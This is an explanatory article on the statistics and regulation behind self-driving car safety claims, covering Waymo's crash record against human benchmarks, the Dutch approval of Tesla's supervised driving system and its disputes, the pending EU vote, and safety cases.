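CARLA's graphics are crude, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that these results carry over to real roads, but their explanation for the failures applies to any simulator. Earlier CARLA tests reused scenes and objects from training, so a model could score well by memorising them. The team therefore forbids training on its new scenes. Waymo's World Model can also generate elephants, but Waymo uses its simulator for both training and testing. It does not explain in its published descriptions which scenes it keeps back for testing. A car that has practised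 with generated elephants may recognise another one in a test and still not be ready for a real elephant.

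## Waymo's crash record: how many miles count as proof

Anyone can count a car's crashes without seeing its code or weights. The count also covers situations that no engineer thought to simulate. But serious crashes are rare, so the count is not very informative until the cars have driven a great many miles, and by then the company has usually replaced the software used for most of those miles.

### The rule of three

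Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. Its true death rate need not be zero, because a fairly dangerous fleet might simply have been lucky. If the rate is *r* deaths per mile and every mile carries the same small risk, the chance of such a clean record is

```
(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−r·n)
```

Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would produce a record this good less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−r·n) to 0.05 gives *r·n* = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or about 3, so the rate is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. After a million miles without a death, for example, the rate is below three per million miles at that confidence level.

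Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet that wants to show it is no worse needs

```
n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles
```

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h), would take about 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about 16 months.

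If the fleet has one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is clearly better than human drivers can take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20 per cent lower would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving it, which would take Waymo some 56 years at its present pace. A larger difference would take fewer miles to prove.

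The figure of 275 million also depends on the human rate, which varies widely by place. On ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). A fleet in Boston would need about three times as many miles as the national average suggests.

Crash rates also depend on whether researchers count crashes or the vehicles involved. A collision between two cars is one crash, but it belongs on both drivers' records. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 vehicles involved in such crashes per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi's record with the lower figure would make it look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

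### 271 million miles

Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), a news report from September, is based on this figure. The "more than 200 million miles" in Waymo's August post is a rounded milestone that the fleet had passed in February, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). An earlier version of Waymo's page listed 220.6 million miles up to the end of March, so the fleet drove 50.7 million miles in the next three months. That is 3.9 million a week, nearly twice the weekly figure that Infobae still quotes.

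Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Its latest peer-reviewed study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million miles up to September 2025 and also accounts for the hour and day of the week.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Difference in the study (95% confidence interval) |
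|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −90% (−78 to −100%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −86% (−80 to −93%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −82% (−77 to −88%) |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance can change the total considerably, and the usual 95 per cent interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8. But even 8.8 crashes would be 85 per cent fewer than 58.

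Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage still too low for a statistically meaningful comparison. Kalra and Paddock's test requires a record with no deaths, so reaching 271 million miles does not mean that the fleet has nearly passed it.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. This reduction is much smaller, probably because a careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

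### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo takes the number of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where it operates, divides that number by the miles people drive there, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Each step introduces uncertainty.

**Unreported crashes.** People do not report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to NHTSA. The agency estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded number for human drivers by 0.68. Without this correction, the human injury rate would be 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

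**Roads and hours.** The benchmark leaves out motorways, so it provides no evidence about how Waymo's cars drive there. On ordinary streets, Scanlon and colleagues found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average, depending on the place, the day and the severity of the crash. Waymo drives a larger share of its miles at night than people do. Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would be in 1.41 to 1.71 times as many crashes per mile as the average driver.

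This adjustment is right for estimating how many crashes Waymo's service prevents. But the night-time rate is high partly because some people drive drunk, so a sober driver at 2 a.m. would probably crash less often than the benchmark.

Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, according to a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Critics quoted by Infobae say that comparing Waymo's cars with the average car on the road, which may be old, mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. The small difference between the study's two figures suggests otherwise. Waymo also says that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes. These are about a quarter of all crashes, so the technology alone would prevent only about one crash in eight.

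Waymo's own staff did most of this analysis. They publish the list of crashes and the mileage in each area, so others can repeat the calculation or choose a different benchmark, but the mileage figures come from the company.

### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that driverless-car companies had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one. They did not correct for unreported human crashes, and they counted doubtful Waymo cases against the company.

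That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The method depends on judgement, but even if the researchers had wrongly dismissed as many Waymo crashes as they counted, the rate would still be 37 per cent lower. None of these crashes was fatal, but that is weak evidence because human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

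Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reported that Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own work. Both analyses find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but their human benchmarks for San Francisco differ sharply. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. They used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its cars drive and adds unreported crashes. The choice of benchmark can greatly change the size of Waymo's advantage. Its current San Francisco rate, 0.67, is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but only about 47 per cent below the IIHS figure of 1.27.

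Teoh and colleagues also found that 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to be milder. The researchers had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they could not correct for this difference.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect using driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of them, against 66 per cent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on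 board. Its cars' airbags deployed 0.05 times per million miles, against 1.06 for human-driven cars, which supports Waymo's reply.

### One record, many versions

The rule of three assumes the same rate *r* for every mile. Waymo's record goes back to 2020, and the company has retrained and replaced its software many times since. About a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, and even those involved more than one version of the software.

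Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. It points out that researchers studying emergency braking also pool cars from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far. But a passenger getting into a Waymo today depends on the current version. The old miles are evidence about that version only if it drives much like its predecessors, or if Waymo has shown that each release is no worse than the one before.

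Suppose a new release has driven 5 million miles, which takes the whole fleet about nine days.

| Event | Expected from human drivers | Expected at Waymo's past rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.05 | Not published |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 1.05 | Under 0.1 |
| Crashes with any injury | 18.9 | 3.4 |

If nobody has died in 5 million miles, the rule of three puts the death rate below 3 per 5 million miles, or 60 per 100 million. That limit is 55 times the human rate, so the clean record is almost no evidence about the death rate. Having no serious-injury crashes is not much better evidence, because average human drivers would also have none in 35 per cent of 5-million-mile stretches. In March, Waymo's page showed a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles, but human drivers would have been expected to have only 1.2 such crashes over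 that distance.

Crashes that cause any injury are common enough to allow a useful comparison with human drivers. Suppose the new release has three such crashes. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have three or fewer less than once in 100,000 tries, so the release is almost certainly safer than human drivers by this measure.

It is much harder to tell whether a new release is worse than its predecessor. Suppose Waymo investigates any release that reaches seven injury crashes in its first 5 million miles. This rule would flag a release as safe as the old one about 5 per cent of the time, and would miss one that was twice as dangerous about half the time.

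But engineers already have some confidence in a release before it goes on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes research on how much road miles add to that confidence. For the release with three injury crashes, the evidence favours "as good as the old version" over "twice as dangerous" by about 3.6 to 1. If testing had already made the engineers 90 per cent sure that the release was as good, they can now be 97 per cent sure. If they were only 50 per cent sure, they can now be 78 per cent sure. In both cases, much of the final confidence comes from the tests before release, which for Waymo are largely simulation.

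Kalra and Paddock mention non-inferiority tests, which check that something is not worse by more than a set margin. Small losses in safety can still add up over a series of releases that all pass. If the margin is 5 per cent and each of ten releases is 5 per cent more dangerous than the one before, the tenth is 63 per cent more dangerous than the version they started from. A developer can prevent this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

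### A fault met once in 100,000 miles

Suppose the cars of a fleet with an excellent average meet a certain situation once in 100,000 miles and always do the wrong thing, and that this injures someone once in 100 encounters. Human drivers in the same situation injure someone once in 10,000 encounters. (All these numbers are invented.)

Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would meet the situation 2,713 times and cause about 27 injury crashes. Adding these to Waymo's actual record would raise its injury rate from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles. Its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82 to 80 per cent, even though the cars would be 100 times as dangerous as people in that situation.

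A new release with the same fault would meet the situation about 50 times in its first 5 million miles and get it wrong every time, yet there would be a 61 per cent chance that nobody had been hurt. The fault would show up within days in a count of mistakes, but probably not in a count of injuries. The school-bus violations, for example, do not appear in Waymo's crash comparisons. Streetsblog made the same criticism of the IIHS study, and Infobae cites Koopman's warning that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases.

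Waymo's nearly 4,000 cars run closely related software, so a fault in one is likely to exist in many others. Human drivers have blind spots too, but these mostly vary from person to person.

The rule of three works for encounters as well as miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a version gets this situation wrong less than once in 1,000 encounters, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. On the road that takes 300 million miles, more than all of Waymo's versions together had driven by June 2026. A simulator can run the encounters far sooner, provided its scenes include the situation.

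## The Dutch approval of Tesla's system: how a regulator judged it

A regulator that approves cars before they go on sale cannot wait for a crash record of hundreds of millions of miles, and it cannot rely on reading the software. Utesch, Brandies and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center argued in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* (European Transport Research Review, 2020) that approval methods based on reviewing source code fail for trained networks. They pointed to the human driving test as a model, since an examiner judges a learner's driving without being able to see the learner's reasoning.

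They proposed four methods:

1. Experiments like those in psychology. Testers vary one thing at a time, such as how much of a traffic sign is hidden, and record how the car reacts. From the results they build a simple model that predicts what it will do in untested situations. Psychologists estimated the capacity of human short-term memory in this way.
2. Penetration testing. Testers try to provoke a dangerous reaction by simple means, such as tape, mud or a torch shone at a camera. They also disconnect components to see whether the rest of the car still reacts safely.
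3. Shadowing. The software runs silently in customers' cars, as in Tesla's shadow mode. Utesch and colleagues liken this to a theory exam.
4. Supervised driving. The software drives in real traffic while a person stands ready to take over, as in a practical exam.

The researchers warned that each result applies to only one software version. They did not decide what a car must achieve to pass, and said experiments were still needed to find out whether the methods work.

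### What the Netherlands approved

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the first such approval in Europe. The system falls under UN Regulation 171, which sets written requirements for driver assistance that steers and controls speed.

Tesla's system did not meet all of them. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of eight studies supporting its application, the company argues that a network trained to imitate human driving is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". But the five exemptions it requested concern what the car does, not how the software works it out. Tesla wanted the car to be able to:

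- start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself on motorways, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can watch the driver
- do the same on other roads
- start such manoeuvres even when the driver has just had a warning to pay attention
- exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration in bends
- sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic

A car with a hand-written planner would need the same exemptions to drive like this, and a tester can measure sideways acceleration without knowing the neural network's weights.

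Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation allows exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe as the rules require. Such an approval is provisional and at first applies only in the country that grants it. Other countries can recognise it individually, and the member states then vote on whether it should apply throughout the EU.

RDW stressed in its approval statement that the system "is not self-driving". The driver may let go of the wheel but remains responsible, and sensors check that the driver is watching the road and has their hands free to take over. Tesla therefore had to show that the software and an attentive driver are safe together, which is much less than the maker of a driverless car would have to show. Tesla relies on this difference when it writes that the system's safety "is not contingent on flawless performance".

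### What RDW tested and what Tesla supplied

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. The most often quoted figures about the programme come from Electrek (2026), but RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives different ones.

| | RDW's account of its own work | Reported test programme and Tesla's material |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | More than 1,000 test runs, and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads | 1.6 million km on EU roads, more than 13,000 customer ride-alongs and over 4,500 track scenarios |
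| Documents | Checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate; its data experts reviewed the statistics | Documentation on more than 400 requirements |

RDW says it also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. The 1.6 million in Electrek's article matches the distance Tesla reports for its own engineering fleet.

RDW does not mention access to source code, weights or training data in either of its explanations. It may still have had access, because manufacturers give it confidential information that it cannot publish. But every check it describes concerns the car's behaviour or data about that behaviour, mostly during supervised driving. RDW tested in extreme weather and dense city traffic, but does not describe any systematic attempt to deceive the system.

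The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, objects that RDW has published neither its test criteria nor its results, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). ETSC also publicly asked whether RDW had tested the system in other EU countries, where roads and traffic differ.

Approval also restricts later updates. Under EU law, a manufacturer must inform the authority of changes to what the approval documents describe, and the authority decides whether the approval still holds. In November 2026 RDW checked two sets of changes before Tesla sent them to customers. One set made the system warn inattentive drivers earlier and required drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that RDW tested this set on its track and on public roads and found no unwanted effects. RDW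 has not said whether it also tests a retrained network when the documented functions stay the same.

RDW also requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual yearly ones, and can investigate further or impose measures.

### Three failed tests an hour

Tesla's most detailed European evidence comes from fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Its test drivers completed 611 runs on them between June and November 2025. The routes have a high concentration of difficult situations, and Tesla says it did not train the network on these routes. Each encounter with a junction, crossing, sign or similar feature counts as one test. The car fails the test if the safety driver has to take over to keep the drive safe or legal.

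| Situation | Tests | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Bus stops | 18,749 | 8 | 99.96% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Bus lanes the car must avoid | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| Giving way to trams | 1,181 | 0 | 100% |
| All 24 kinds | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.0% |

The car passed 99 per cent of the tests overall, and Tesla classes none of the failures as safety-critical. But the runs took about 730 hours in total, so the car failed about three tests an hour. The number of takeovers may be lower, because one takeover at a junction with traffic lights might count as two failures. This failure rate may be acceptable with an attentive driver, but a driverless car would have nobody to take over.

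The company also reports that its engineering fleet drove 993,940 miles in Europe with the system on, and that the system caused no collisions. This is weak evidence about serious crashes. Customers driving recent Teslas by hand in Europe had 0.28 major collisions per million miles, so they would have a 75 per cent chance of covering that distance without one. Tesla's trained test drivers also drove 1.95 million miles by hand without a collision.

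### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

In June 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and Swedish regulators its own published safety statistics. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised the statistics, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) summarised the researchers' view as "misleading marketing".

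In Tesla's own studies, how safe the system looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. The table gives major collisions per million miles in 2025. "Recent Teslas" have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, that "older Teslas" lack.

| Road | System on, North America | Older Teslas by hand, North America | Recent Teslas by hand, North America | Recent Teslas by hand, Europe |
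|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.118 | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Main roads | 0.144 | 1.390 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Busy town streets | 0.383 | 1.483 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 2.058 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

On motorways, the system had 82 per cent fewer major collisions than older Teslas and 45 per cent fewer than recent ones, but no fewer than recent Teslas in Europe. On local streets, the difference from Teslas in Europe is small enough to be due to chance. On main roads, the system had clearly fewer major collisions in every comparison.

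Even the fairer comparisons do not isolate the software's effect, because a person was supervising it and could intervene, and drivers chose when to switch it on. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, time of day or traffic density, and that the results are not causal estimates. RDW also writes that the American and European software versions are not comparable. If so, collisions in North America are poor evidence about the version RDW approved.

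RDW denied that Tesla's data had been misleading, as NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports. It said it had compared test cars using the system in Europe with the most recent Teslas without it, and had not relied on Tesla's information alone. The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval.

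RDW's choice of baseline avoids the worst problem with Tesla's headline figures. But 1.8 million kilometres is too short a distance to measure how often serious crashes happen. RDW could have compared more frequent events, such as emergency braking, which Tesla says was 77 to 97 per cent rarer in Europe with the system on. Even then, trained test drivers drove the cars with the system, while customers drove the ordinary Teslas. RDW has not published its analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how it dealt with this difference.

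RDW's public claim also became more cautious. Its approval statement called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. After the June debate, RDW wrote "at least as safe as", which is all that EU law requires.

In the same explanation, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". Recent Teslas driven by hand in Europe would be expected to have about four major collisions over that distance. The record is therefore more informative than the test mileage, but RDW does not define "relevant incident".

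Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology* describes emails in which some officials from other European regulators expressed marked doubts about the system and its claimed benefits. Before the approval, Tesla repeatedly announced dates on which it expected a decision. RDW normally does not comment on applications, but it responded with a statement. It also answered a public "call to action" by Tesla, explaining which steps the law requires.

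ETSC questioned whether such systems improve safety at all. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* quotes Jennifer Homendy, head of the NTSB, who said after an inquiry into two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system that such systems are mainly "convenience features".

### A speed margin that anyone can check

Tesla's system lets the driver set a margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit. Until November the maximum was 50 per cent. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC called on governments to reject it. Germany demanded a lower maximum before it would support EU approval.

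On 3 November RDW approved a maximum of 10 per cent, as Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) adds that the margin now returns to zero each time the car starts. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The new rule fits on one line:

```
highest speed = detected limit × (1 + margin),   margin at most 0.10
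```

In a 30 km/h zone, the car may now drive at up to 33 km/h, down from 45. Anyone can read this limit and use a GPS speedometer to test whether the car keeps to it, regardless of what the network has learned.

But the formula starts from the limit the car has detected. If the software mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h road, the formula allows 55. In July 2026 the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested the system in Brussels, and SicurAUTO.it reports that it broke the 30 km/h limit on 16 of 29 stretches, at an average of 44 km/h. The car often displayed the wrong limit. The old margin also allowed up to 45 km/h when the car had the correct limit, so the published result does not show how much of the speeding came from wrongly detected limits, which a lower margin does not fix.

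ETSC considers even a 10 per cent margin illegal, because Regulation 171 forbids a driver-set offset that takes the car above the speed limit it has detected. RDW says the system may use the margin when safety and traffic flow require it. It called the November revisions minor changes that leave the approval valid.

### The vote in Brussels

By early December 2026, the EU had not decided whether to approve Tesla's system. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the member states' committee had moved its meeting to 15 December. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) reports that the agenda lists the system "with possible vote".

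Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The twelve that already allow the system have 28.6 per cent of the population. Adding Germany, which supports rapid approval, would bring that to 47.1 per cent. Adding France, which has not announced its position, would bring it to 62.4 per cent, so at least one more country would still have to agree. Countries that recognised the Dutch approval can still vote against it, and they do not all apply it in the same way. Italy, for example, still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

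*Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports a letter in which the European Commission wrote that everyone involved considered further technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November.

If the committee rejects the proposal, Article 39 requires the Dutch authority to withdraw its provisional approval after six months. RDW had earlier written that the approval would remain valid in the Netherlands. ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected.

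### What other regimes require

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so regulators can judge a system by its record in traffic, but only after the public has been exposed to it. The Dutch regulator, RDW, examined Tesla's system before the public could use it, with data from far fewer miles of driving.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers vehicles that can drive without a person watching the road. The government must authorise them before use, under safety principles meant to make them at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. Tesla's supervised system falls outside this scheme. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) describes a possible route to British approval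 through a newer version of UN Regulation 171.

The UN forum behind Regulation 171 has also drafted rules for automated driving systems, which drive without supervision. The draft rules require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and reporting once the cars are in service.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer divides a broad claim, such as "this car can drive safely in Austin", into smaller ones, one of which might be that the car stays stopped for school buses. Evidence for that claim could include the results of 3,000 simulated encounters, tests of how well the cameras recognise each pattern of lights, and the procedure for remote workers who answer queries from the car. An auditor can then ask whether the training data included every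 make of bus in the city, and what happens if a worker gives the wrong answer.

An auditor can read much of this evidence, though not the weights, and can also check whether engineers repeat the tests after every retraining. But the manufacturer writes the safety case, and an auditor may miss a danger that the manufacturer leaves out. Before August 2025, a safety case for Waymo's cars might have shown that they recognised school buses but left out the risk that a car might drive past a bus to get out of its way. Reports from cars in service can reveal such an omission, provided the manufacturer records mistakes as well as crashes.
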